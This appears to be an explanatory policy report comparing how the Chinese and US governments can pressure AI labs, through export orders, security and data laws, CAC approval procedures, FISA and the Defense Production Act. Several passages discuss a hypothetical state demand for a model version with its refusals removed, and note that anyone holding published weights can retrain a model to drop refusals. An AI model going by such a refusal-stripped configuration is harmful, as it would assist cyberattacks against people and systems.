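# State Leverage over AI Labs in China and the United States

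## What state leverage over an AI lab means

State leverage is a government's ability to change what a company does by making refusal harmful to the company, whether or not a law requires compliance. China and the United States both used it on AI companies in 2026. In April, China's top planning agency ordered Meta, the American owner of Facebook, to give up its purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese roots (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). In June, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from two of its models. Anthropic objected publicly but switched both off for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

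An AI lab is a company that trains leading general-purpose AI models. Manus builds agents but does not train such models itself, so it falls just outside this definition. The same agency could still block a foreign purchase of a lab in the same way.

### Orders, pressure and independence

Leverage is a capacity, so a government can have it without using it. A lab that guesses what officials want and does it unasked has yielded to leverage. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) defines power between states and AI companies more broadly, as either side's ability to influence, constrain or enable the other. Companies use their power when they lobby, threaten to relocate or keep their models closed to inspection. State leverage is only the government's side of this relationship. It includes favours such as subsidies, priority access to chips and protection from antitrust cases,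 which Singh and Reuel say strengthen companies, because the government can also withdraw them.

Compelled cooperation is the help a company gives a government because of a legal order or a credible threat. Informal pressure means requests, summonses, warnings or favours made without a published legal order. The two overlap, since a telephone warning can be credible enough to compel a company to cooperate. Americans call informal pressure jawboning, and *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier 2026) gives an old example. In the early 1960s critics accused President Kennedy of threatening steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to keep them from raising prices. The alleged threat used powers over investigations and contracts to influence prices.

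American courts have disagreed about how strong a threat must be to count as coercion. One federal appeals court looked for pressure that would "overwhelm" the company. Lakier thinks the Supreme Court rejected that test in 2024, in *NRA v. Vullo*, and that an official who uses a threat to suppress speech now violates the First Amendment even if the threat is small or fails. A definition of state leverage needs no such threshold, because leverage comes in degrees. The constitutional rule also covers only some kinds of state pressure. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, ties the constitutional problem to pressure that concerns speech, so a demand about steel prices might well fall outside it.

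Lab independence is a lab's ability to refuse its government's demands, contest them and keep operating. A lab can have some of these abilities without the others. In June, Anthropic contested the order within hours of receiving it, but obeyed it.

### Leverage without ownership

*Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2014) argued that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies than its shareholding suggests, and more control over private ones. State-owned companies paid the state little or nothing in dividends, and it often failed to carry through major decisions at them. Large private companies relied on political connections and government support, and officials had extralegal ways of controlling them. A company could grow by staying close to the state and delivering what the Party wanted, or it could keep its distance and risk being marginalised. Milhaupt and Zheng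 call the result capture, and they include capture of the state by companies, since a company close to officials can bend rules in its own favour.

Their article predates DeepSeek by about nine years, and the state has added tools since. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that during a crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, state entities took board seats at some of them. The state usually does this through a special management share, a holding of about 1% that carries extra rights. It needs almost no ownership to gain this leverage, just as Kennedy needed no shares in the steel companies.

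Leverage also differs from ordinary regulation, although both put pressure on companies to comply. An ordinary rule binds every company of a kind, and companies can read it beforehand and work out the penalty. A rule becomes leverage when officials have discretion over whom to apply it to and why. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, required recommendation services to "actively transmit positive energy", wording that Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. Such a duty is useless as a general standard, but it lets a regulator find almost any company in breach.

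The American equivalent is the is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named product. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, which treats this power as the likely basis of the June order. The letters rest on a public statute, but officials decide who receives them, and the government gave no public reason for singling out Anthropic.

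### The labs and the bodies that press them

The main Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese labs are short of chips and capital, as Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*: Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. This gives Chinese labs good reason to please a government that can supply both. American labs have far more money but rely on investors' patience. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on state control of advanced AI, describes them as commercially fragile because borrowing far exceeds earnings. A public quarrel with Washington could frighten investors long before any court ruled on it.

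| Country | Body | Its hold over a lab |
|---|---|---|
| China | CAC | Checks and registers public AI services (the security assessment and filing); writes content rules |
| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Licenses telecoms and internet businesses; steers industrial support |
| China | Ministry of Commerce | Controls technology exports; jointly leads the security review of foreign investment |
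| China | Ministry of State Security | Runs intelligence and counter-espionage work and can call on companies for help |
| China | National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Shapes industrial policy; houses the office that can forbid or undo a foreign purchase |
| China | Chinese Communist Party | Directs the ministries; runs party organisations (Party units) inside companies |
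| United States | White House | Issues executive orders and directs the agencies |
| United States | Commerce Department | Requires export licences, sometimes through an is-informed letter |
| United States | Pentagon | Buys AI; can make a supply chain risk designation, which bars a supplier from some or all federal work |
| United States | Intelligence agencies | Buy AI; seek surveillance orders, many of them secret |
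| United States | Congress | Writes statutes, issues subpoenas and questions executives at hearings |
| United States | States | Pass their own AI laws; their attorneys general sue |
| United States | Courts | Enforce the other bodies' orders or strike them down |

Influence over AI policy has shifted among Chinese government bodies. Singer and Sheehan write that the science ministry led from 2017 to early 2020, the CAC dominated until late 2022, and the planning commission gained ground after ChatGPT made Chinese leaders realize how far behind they were. They see a cycle in which leaders loosen control to promote growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. A lab in Beijing may therefore face quite different demands from one year to the next, even if the laws stay much the same.

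Agencies compete in both countries, and a company can sometimes play one against another. But China has no body outside the chain of command, because the Party stands above every ministry and the courts. In the United States, a judge can void a Pentagon decision, and the Pentagon must comply.

### Three questions about one demand

In every case, the questions are what the state can demand, what consequences the lab faces if it refuses, and whether the lab can contest the demand where outsiders can see.

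Suppose an official in each country demands that a lab hand over a copy of its model that will carry out tasks the public version refuses, such as planning a cyberattack. The official also wants the lab to drop its usage restrictions, the terms that forbid certain uses.

The US government can use export law to stop a lab from supplying a model, as it did with the June order, but it has less power to make a lab build or hand over a different one. Apart from rare use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first, the government cannot compel private companies to work for it and has to attract them, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). It is far from clear that the Act covers a demand to remove safeguards.

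A Chinese official could cite broadly worded security law, or make the demand through the Party without citing any law. For many Chinese models, the demand would also be partly unnecessary. Chan notes that Chinese labs often publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals. The demand would still matter for unreleased models and for getting help from the engineers who know them best.

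Refusing a government demand can hurt a lab in either country. A Chinese lab needs its CAC registration to offer a public service at home, so a stalled filing could leave it with nothing to sell there. Its managers will also know the cases Singer and Sheehan recount: a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba, the last-minute suspension of its affiliate Ant Group's stock market listing, and an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi right after its American listing. Those were formally enforcement cases, and nobody has shown that they were punishment for refusing a demand. Founders can also face personal consequences. During the Manus review, Beijing reportedly stopped two co-founders from leaving the country, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026).

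An American lab that refused a government demand could lose its government contracts. It could also be designated a supply chain risk, as Anthropic was in early 2026 during its dispute with the Pentagon. The government could also use an unrelated power, such as export controls. In its June export letter, the Commerce Department threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, as PYMNTS reported in *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). There is no public proof that the letter was connected to the Pentagon dispute, but a lab deciding whether to refuse one agency has to consider how the others might respond.

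The countries differ most in whether outsiders would learn that a lab had refused a state demand. An American lab can publish the demand and sue, so customers, rivals and Congress could follow the dispute. Publicity does not guarantee that the lab will win. The Commerce Department lifted the June restrictions on the 30th (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*) after a government review, not a court judgment.

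Chinese companies push back, and sometimes they succeed. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs. Scholars criticised it in articles and at roundtables, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer. But that rule applied to the whole industry. A lab facing a demand addressed to it alone would have no draft to comment on, and going public would itself be a provocation.

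### Why the evidence is lopsided

American disputes leave a public record because companies sue, publish and leak. Anthropic disclosed the minute the June order arrived, and a US official then confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent it. The public record is still incomplete. The government does not publish is-informed letters, so the public knew about this one chiefly because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Lakier similarly notes that informal pressure is so much easier to hide than formal action that nobody can say how much of it there is. The known American cases overrepresent companies that decided to fight.

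Disputes in China rarely reach a public court, and Chinese companies seldom announce that they have refused an official, so a lack of recorded refusals proves little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials make 200 demands and labs refuse 20 of them. If half of the refusals become public, the record will show about ten. If each has only a 1% chance of becoming public, there is about an 82% chance that none will. At that rate of disclosure, an empty record is almost as likely when labs refuse one demand in ten as when they refuse none. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review that compares AI institutions in the United States, China and France, also treats missing evidence as leaving a question open, not as establishing absence. The empty record does suggest that labs do not often fight their government in public, since some of those fights would have been recorded.

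Each kind of evidence answers only part of the three questions. Statutes establish what officials may demand and the formal penalty for refusing, but not how often officials use the power or whether labs give way before anyone invokes it. Court records give more detail, because both sides file evidence and a judge gives reasons, but they cover only disputes that someone was willing and able to litigate. Declassified files can reveal secret demands, though usually years later.

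A published order proves that a government acted on a known date, but it may prove little more. The Manus order was a single sentence without explanation, and the law firm O'Melveny had to infer its legal basis from the name of the office that issued it. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, suggests several likely motives, including control of technology exports and concern that Manus's move to Singapore looked like an attempt to escape Chinese rules, but the commission has given no reasons.

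Press reports are often the only evidence of informal pressure. The reported travel limits on Manus's founders, for example, are important if true but don't appear in the published order. The reliability of such reports depends largely on who talked to the reporter and why. Statistical studies can find patterns across thousands of companies, such as whether firms with state shareholders behave differently. It is harder to establish cause from these studies, because a company may prosper through its ties to officials or may have attracted those ties by prospering. Tests of models show which questions a model will answer, but not why it refuses others. A Chinese model may refuse a question about politics because of a CAC rule, a phone call from an official or the lab's own caution.

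## What Chinese statutes require of AI companies

China regulates AI without a general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Legislators instead added one article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. The new article, Article 20, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), commits the state to support AI research, computing power and training data and to strengthen its monitoring of risks, but it creates no duty for companies. A lab's duties come from laws on intelligence, cybersecurity and data that bind every kind of business, and from narrower rules that the CAC and the ministries issue.

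### Help for the security services

The National Intelligence Law dates from 2017 and was amended in 2018. *中華人民共和国国家情報法（仮訳）* (2026), a translation that Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, updated in March, shows no later amendment. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn of it (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国国家情报法*, 2017). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require the help they need. With approval and the right papers, officers may enter restricted premises, question people and take away files (Article 16). They may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, for which the state must pay (Article 17).

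The Cybersecurity Law applies more directly to technology companies. Article 30 (Article 28 before the 2025 amendment) requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. Anyone who provides a service over a network is a network operator, so the duty covers any lab with a public chatbot. Article 70 sets fines for companies that withhold this support and then ignore an order to comply, and for the managers responsible (translation by JETRO, 2026).

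Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal cases. The agencies must first go through a "strict" approval process, but it is internal and involves no judge. Officials class the law as security legislation. The legal department of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology printed it with the counter-espionage and intelligence laws in a handbook for national security education, *全民国家安全教育法治宣传手册* (2022).

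It is unclear whether Chinese law could require a lab to remove a model's refusals for the state. Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. That includes a file of model weights, so Article 35 could oblige a lab to hand over a model it already has. Retraining the model to remove its refusals would be new work, and officials would have to demand it as "technical support and assistance", a phrase the Cybersecurity Law leaves undefined. A lawyer could argue that a duty to assist does not include building something new. No published Chinese ruling seems to settle the point.

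Companies must also report flaws in their software to the state. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires providers to fix security defects at once and report them. Under a 2021 rule from the industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry, a provider that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days, so the ministry learns of some flaws while they are still exploitable. The rule also generally forbids publishing a flaw before a fix exists, and forbids disclosing an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. If a Chinese lab found a serious flaw in foreign software while testing a model, the two-day deadline would not apply, since the product is not its own. The lab could warn the foreign maker, but it could not tell a foreign safety institute.

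The formal penalties are lopsided:

| Duty | Provisions | Heaviest stated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Support intelligence work | National Intelligence Law, Articles 7, 14 and 28 | None for refusing as such; up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution |
| Give the security agencies technical support | Cybersecurity Law, Articles 30 and 70 | RMB 500,000 (about $74,000) |
| Hand over data to the security agencies | Data Security Law, Articles 35 and 48 | RMB 500,000 |
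| Report software flaws | Cybersecurity Law, Articles 24 and 62 | RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million) if the harm is exceptionally severe |
| Remove banned content | Cybersecurity Law, Articles 49, 52 and 69 | RMB 10 million and loss of the business licence |
| Withhold data from foreign courts and police unless Beijing approves | Data Security Law, Articles 36 and 48 | RMB 5 million and loss of the business licence |

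A company can be fined twenty times more for leaving banned content online than for refusing to help state security. The $74,000 fine for refusing is trivial for a company the size of Alibaba, so the drafters either did not expect companies to refuse or did not rely on fines to stop them. Managers have more to fear, because they can be fined up to RMB 100,000 personally and detained if officials call their refusal obstruction. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law also lets provincial authorities summon the head of a company for an "interview" when they find a significant security risk, so a summons that looks like informal pressure can have a statutory basis.

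### Getting a public AI service approved

The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC issued with six other bodies, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover labs that only do research or build tools for a company's internal use. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot.

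Most of the detail is in a technical document of 2024 from TC260, a standards committee. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes TC260 as the body that turns CAC policy into technical requirements, which the CAC then enforces. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The lab checks its training data. It samples each source and drops any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then inspects at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96% must pass.
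2. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and breach of trade secrets.
3. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of those questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.
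4. It sends the results to the provincial CAC office with its keyword list, its test questions, a description of its data and a way to use the model. Officials then question the model themselves.
5. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC, which may ask for changes. If the CAC is satisfied, it publishes the service's name and filing number, and the lab must display them.

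The lab must file its algorithm separately, within ten working days of launch. A company that builds on another developer's model must use one already filed with the CAC, which rules out American models.

The questions a model must answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. To pass, a lab has to train its model to give acceptable answers instead of refusing every political question, which takes more work and gives officials more room to object.

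Article 4 of the measures requires services to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of civic virtues. It bars them from generating content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the national image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads pornography or false and harmful information. Article 14 requires a lab that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the model (by retraining if need be) and report the matter. Article 19 requires labs to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical and data support.

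Filing is in effect a licence rather than a notification, because a lab can't safely launch until it receives a filing number. The measures set no deadline for the CAC's decision, so outsiders could hardly tell a deliberately stalled filing from a slow review.

### Technology, data and people that may not leave

The commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 they added AI interactive interfaces, such as speech recognition, and personalised recommendation based on data analysis. To export a restricted technology, a company applies to its provincial commerce department, which has 30 working days to review the application. If the department approves, it issues a letter of intent, and only then may the company begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer. The company then submits the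 signed contract, and the department decides within 15 working days whether to grant the licence. The contract takes effect when the department issues the licence.

Export here includes licensing a patent, passing on know-how or providing technical services, whether through trade, investment or technical cooperation. The sale of a whole company can therefore fall under the catalogue, which is one reason lawyers suspected that the order against the Manus sale was based on it. Free downloads of model weights are harder to classify, since giving a file away is not obviously trade, investment or cooperation. If officials decided that it was, they could stop a lab's open releases without a new statute, either by interpreting the existing rules to cover them or by adding an entry to the catalogue.

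Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without Beijing's approval. Cory points out that this applies to all data, however trivial, and that the law does not explain how to get approval. A Chinese lab that received an American subpoena could comply with one government only by disobeying the other. Cory also writes that the statute requires Chinese companies to hand over data generated overseas when asked. This goes further than the text of Article 35, which neither mentions nor excludes overseas data.

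The State Council's exit and entry rules, published in July 2026 and in force since 15 September, extend state control to people's travel abroad. The authorities may bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security (黃, *怕都跑去美國？*, 2026). A criminal investigation can also lead to a ban. People who engage in illegal activities abroad can be barred from leaving for between six months and three years after they return (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

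The Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 already allowed authorities to stop anyone from leaving China if their departure might endanger national security or interests, and some AI staff reportedly needed permission to travel months before September. The new rules add a ground for exit bans that closely fits AI engineers. Because technical services count as exports, an engineer who takes unlicensed know-how to a foreign employer could break the technology trade rules and then lose the right to travel. It is not yet publicly known how widely officials will apply this. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the terms can be "vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that only actual cases will show their reach.

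### The dispute over Article 7

Foreign governments deciding whether to trust Chinese technology have relied on Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law more than on any provision above. Weeks after the law passed, Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing, argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that older security laws told citizens to guard against spies, while this one created a duty to help with intelligence gathering. The law does not authorise anyone to refuse. It punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work but does not distinguish obstruction from simply failing to help. Cory calls the result a standing obligation that exists whether or not an agency ever uses it.

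Others have read the article even more strongly. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* held that the duty applies "regardless of geographic boundaries". The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) concluded that the only prudent course was to treat all Chinese citizens and companies as potential intelligence collectors.

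Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation project China Law Translate, disagrees about what the text means. In a 2024 essay he argued that it is far from clear that Article 7 was meant to require anyone to actively help gather information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own. It requires help only "in accordance with law", and other statutes, such as the one on personal information, could limit it. Article 11 directs intelligence agencies to collect information about harmful conduct by foreign bodies or people colluding with them, which is closer to counter-espionage than to industrial spying. Daum still thought a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist whatever the statute meant, and he wrote in the essay's title that the law's wording "doesn't matter".

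Daum's reading fits the wording of Article 7 better, because the article does not explicitly forbid refusal, as another Chinese law does. The Counterespionage Law of 2014, as China Justice Observer (2020) translates it, required people to give investigators evidence and added that they "may not refuse to do so". The 2023 revision kept that language. Tanner also noted that the drafters of Article 7 softened the bill before it passed and removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help.

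But the "in accordance with law" limit gives a lab little protection, because other Chinese laws impose many duties to help. A lab that refuses technical support breaks Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, and Article 70 explicitly penalises the refusal. Under the Criminal Law, intentionally obstructing state security work, even without violence, is punishable by up to three years in prison if the consequences are serious. Foreign debate has focused on Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which is the vaguest provision available. Even if Daum is right about Article 7, a lab's lawyer would still have to advise that refusal is illegal.

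Daum's reading of Article 11 can also be challenged. Article 2 describes intelligence work as serving major state decisions and protecting economic and social development, a description Tanner thought could cover almost any subject. Article 10 lets agencies work both in China and abroad. An agency that wanted a lab's help with spying overseas could cite those articles as a basis.

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, had a commercial interest in whether the duty applies overseas. It submitted an opinion by the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun to American regulators, arguing that the law did not apply to its foreign subsidiaries or their staff. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* pointed out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also its deputy Party secretary. The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed the opinion, but said in a disclaimer that its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.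 According to the Financial Times, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs accepted that organisations must assist intelligence work, but told reporters that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad. This is a weak guarantee, because the foreign ministry has no authority over the intelligence services.

Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, analysed the Zhong Lun opinion in 2019 and was not convinced by it. Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reported his view that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor, a hidden way into its equipment. Clarke argued that if the state recognises no outside limit on its power, reading one statute cannot show what a company is free to refuse. Cory responds to Daum with a similar argument, that whatever the legal limits of Article 7, China has no independent court to enforce them and no transparency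 rule that would reveal a breach.

This argument is strong when the request comes from the Ministry of State Security. It probably overstates the power of a county police officer who arrives without the required papers, since a company's lawyer can cite the approval rules and ask for the papers. Huawei has always said that no government ever asked it to do intelligence work, and reading the statutes can't settle whether that is true.

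### Protection on paper

The National Intelligence Law does limit intelligence agencies. They must respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations (Article 8), and must not exceed their powers or leak trade secrets (Article 19). In 2019 the foreign ministry stressed these obligations in response to American criticism of Huawei (Global Times, 2019). Under Article 27, any person or organisation may report abuses, and the authorities must investigate and not retaliate. Tanner doubted that a company could complain to anyone but the agencies themselves, and found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it.

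To challenge an order in court, a lab would have to sue under a separate statute, the Administrative Litigation Law. Article 12 lets companies sue over fines, detention, the loss of a licence and unlawful demands to perform duties, so a lab fined under Article 70 of the Cybersecurity Law could in theory challenge the fine. Article 13 excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and an agency might invoke that exclusion for an intelligence request. Under Article 56 the challenged order normally stays in force while the case proceeds, so a lab that sued over a demand for its weights could well have to hand them over before the first hearing.

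The CAC's ties to the Party further complicate suing it. Administrative suits can be brought against government agencies but not against the Party. Cory cites the legal scholar Jamie Horsley, who found that the CAC is formally listed under the Party's Central Committee and is one institution with two names. The CAC also helps write the law it enforces. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, the CAC's other name, among the principal drafters of the 2025 amendment.

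The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, was supposed to reassure entrepreneurs after the crackdown on technology companies. It promises private firms equal treatment, forbids unlawful fines and seizures of property, and bans police from pursuing companies in other provinces for profit. These provisions address real grievances, mostly against cash-strapped local governments. However, the law gives companies no right to decline a security request, and it requires private businesses to support the Party's leadership and safeguard national interests.

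There is no public record of an AI company using any of these routes against a security demand. A lab that wanted to would need a lawyer willing to take the case, and Tanner noted that rules from 2016 punish lawyers for statements that officials consider a threat to national security. Publicizing the demand is also risky, because the demand itself may be a state secret. Under Article 29 of the National Intelligence Law, leaking state secrets about intelligence work can lead to 15 days' detention or prosecution. Legislators have since added a looser category of "work secrets", which makes it less clear what counts as secret, according to NKK (2025), a Swedish research centre on China. A lab could still complain quietly under Article 27, and the authorities would have to keep its name confidential, so even a successful complaint could leave no public record.

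## What American statutes require of AI companies

Congress, like China's legislature, has passed no general AI law. American officials who want something from a lab have to use statutes written for telephone companies, arms makers, exporters and government suppliers. None of these imposes a duty as broad as Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. Each applies only to certain companies and certain kinds of help, and most give the company some way to object. Much of the legal uncertainty is about whether a lab and its model fit the categories in these statutes.

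### Help for the intelligence agencies

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets and handle the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve the certification for up to a year, but it does not review each target. The government then sends directives to individual companies. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

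Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a directive under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The term covers telecoms carriers, messaging services and companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. In April 2024 Congress extended it to any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants.

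Congress made this change because the government had lost in court. In 2022 a company whose name is still secret argued that it was not a provider for some of what a directive demanded, and the surveillance court agreed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. The New York Times reported that the company ran data centres for cloud computing. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that opposed the change, says officials deliberately drafted broad wording to hide this. Goitein (2026), who works there, told Congress that the government can now compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies. The campaign group Restore the Fourth reports that the provision's scope is now narrower, but the details are classified.

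A lab with a public chatbot probably qualified as a provider under Section 702 even before 2024, because it processes customers' text on computers it owns or rents, though no published ruling confirms this. If it does qualify, the government can direct it to hand over a foreign user's conversations and uploaded files. Section 702 concerns the collection of communications, so it would be a poor basis for demanding model weights and a worse one for demanding a new model.

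Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it briefly, and it lapsed on 12 June. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and transitional rules keep directives issued before the lapse in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Companies that comply keep their legal immunity. A company can instead challenge a directive before the court, which can hold it in contempt if it loses and still refuses to comply. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target.

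Supporters of the section want to renew it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November. One bill would extend the section unchanged, while another would narrow the definition of a provider and require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications.

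A senior FBI official can use a national security letter to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a communications provider without a judge's approval. The FBI cannot use the letter to obtain the content of messages. It can add a gag order by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation or someone's safety. The company may still consult a lawyer, and since 2015 it has been able to make the government justify the gag in court. It may publish the number of letters it receives only in broad ranges, so a company that reports "0 to 499" may have received none.

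### Warrants and the All Writs Act

Investigators in a criminal case normally need a warrant to read an American user's conversations, which a judge issues on finding probable cause. The CLOUD Act of 2018 explicitly requires American providers to hand over data they control even if they store it overseas. China's Data Security Law does not address this point.

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to the exercise of their other powers. Judges have used it to make companies help carry out warrants. In 1977 the Supreme Court approved such an order against New York Telephone because the company was closely enough connected to the case, the burden on it was small, and the FBI could not have carried out the warrant without its help. In 2016 the Justice Department used the act to try to make Apple write new software to help unlock a dead gunman's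 iPhone, but dropped the demand before the court ruled on Apple's objections.

Courts have therefore not settled whether a judge could use the All Writs Act to order a lab to write new software. But even on the broadest reading of the Act, an order must support a case already before the court. A judge might order a lab to help search a suspect's account, but an official who wanted a model that would plan cyberattacks for general use would have no warrant for such an order to help carry out.

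### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting the government make a company produce something. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and perform them before other work, and Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains several other powers, including one to demand information.

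Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, an agency places a "rated" order with a company under Commerce Department rules. The company must normally accept it and deliver ahead of its ordinary customers. The Act protects the company from claims for damages if this delays their orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, but the maximum fine is $10,000. An injunction is the more serious threat, since a company that defied one would be in contempt of court.

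In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the information power to make AI companies report training runs above 10^26 computing operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The statute did not change, so a later president could impose a similar duty without going back to Congress, as long as the power was still in force. The government would then learn what a lab is building but would gain no control over the model.

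Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress moved its expiry from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). After that date, the administration announced up to $150 million for refineries under the Act on 8 October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), and Trump signed a memorandum on 22 October invoking it for oil production and refining (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026). These announcements suggest that Congress extended the Act again, but because they concern funding, they are weaker evidence that the power to place priority orders is still in force.

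The same Act gives the president permanent power to block foreign takeovers. This is the closest American counterpart to the power Beijing used against the sale of Manus.

### Whether the Act can reach a model

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, whose Pentagon contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials said they could use the software even without Anthropic's agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of designating the company a supply chain risk. No court considered the threat. The AP's *What to know about Defense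 Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* cites some experts who said such a use would be unprecedented.

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government's power over the company under the Act depends on what it demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides.

The government's case is strongest if it wants a model the lab already sells, but without the contract's usage restrictions. The lab would have nothing to build, and the Act lets the president impose an order on anyone he finds "capable" of performing it. The lab's best answer is that Commerce Department rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale. A usage restriction that applies to every customer looks like one of those terms. The government could reply that the phrase means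 things like price and delivery, since a company free to set any terms it liked could avoid every priority order. A lab that had waived the restriction for another customer would have a weaker argument.

Forcing a lab to retrain a model so that it stops refusing requests would be harder. The same rules let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, so a lab that has never offered the retrained model could reject the order on that ground. But the Commerce Department could amend that rule, since it is only a regulation, and any lab that trained the original model is plainly "capable" of retraining it.

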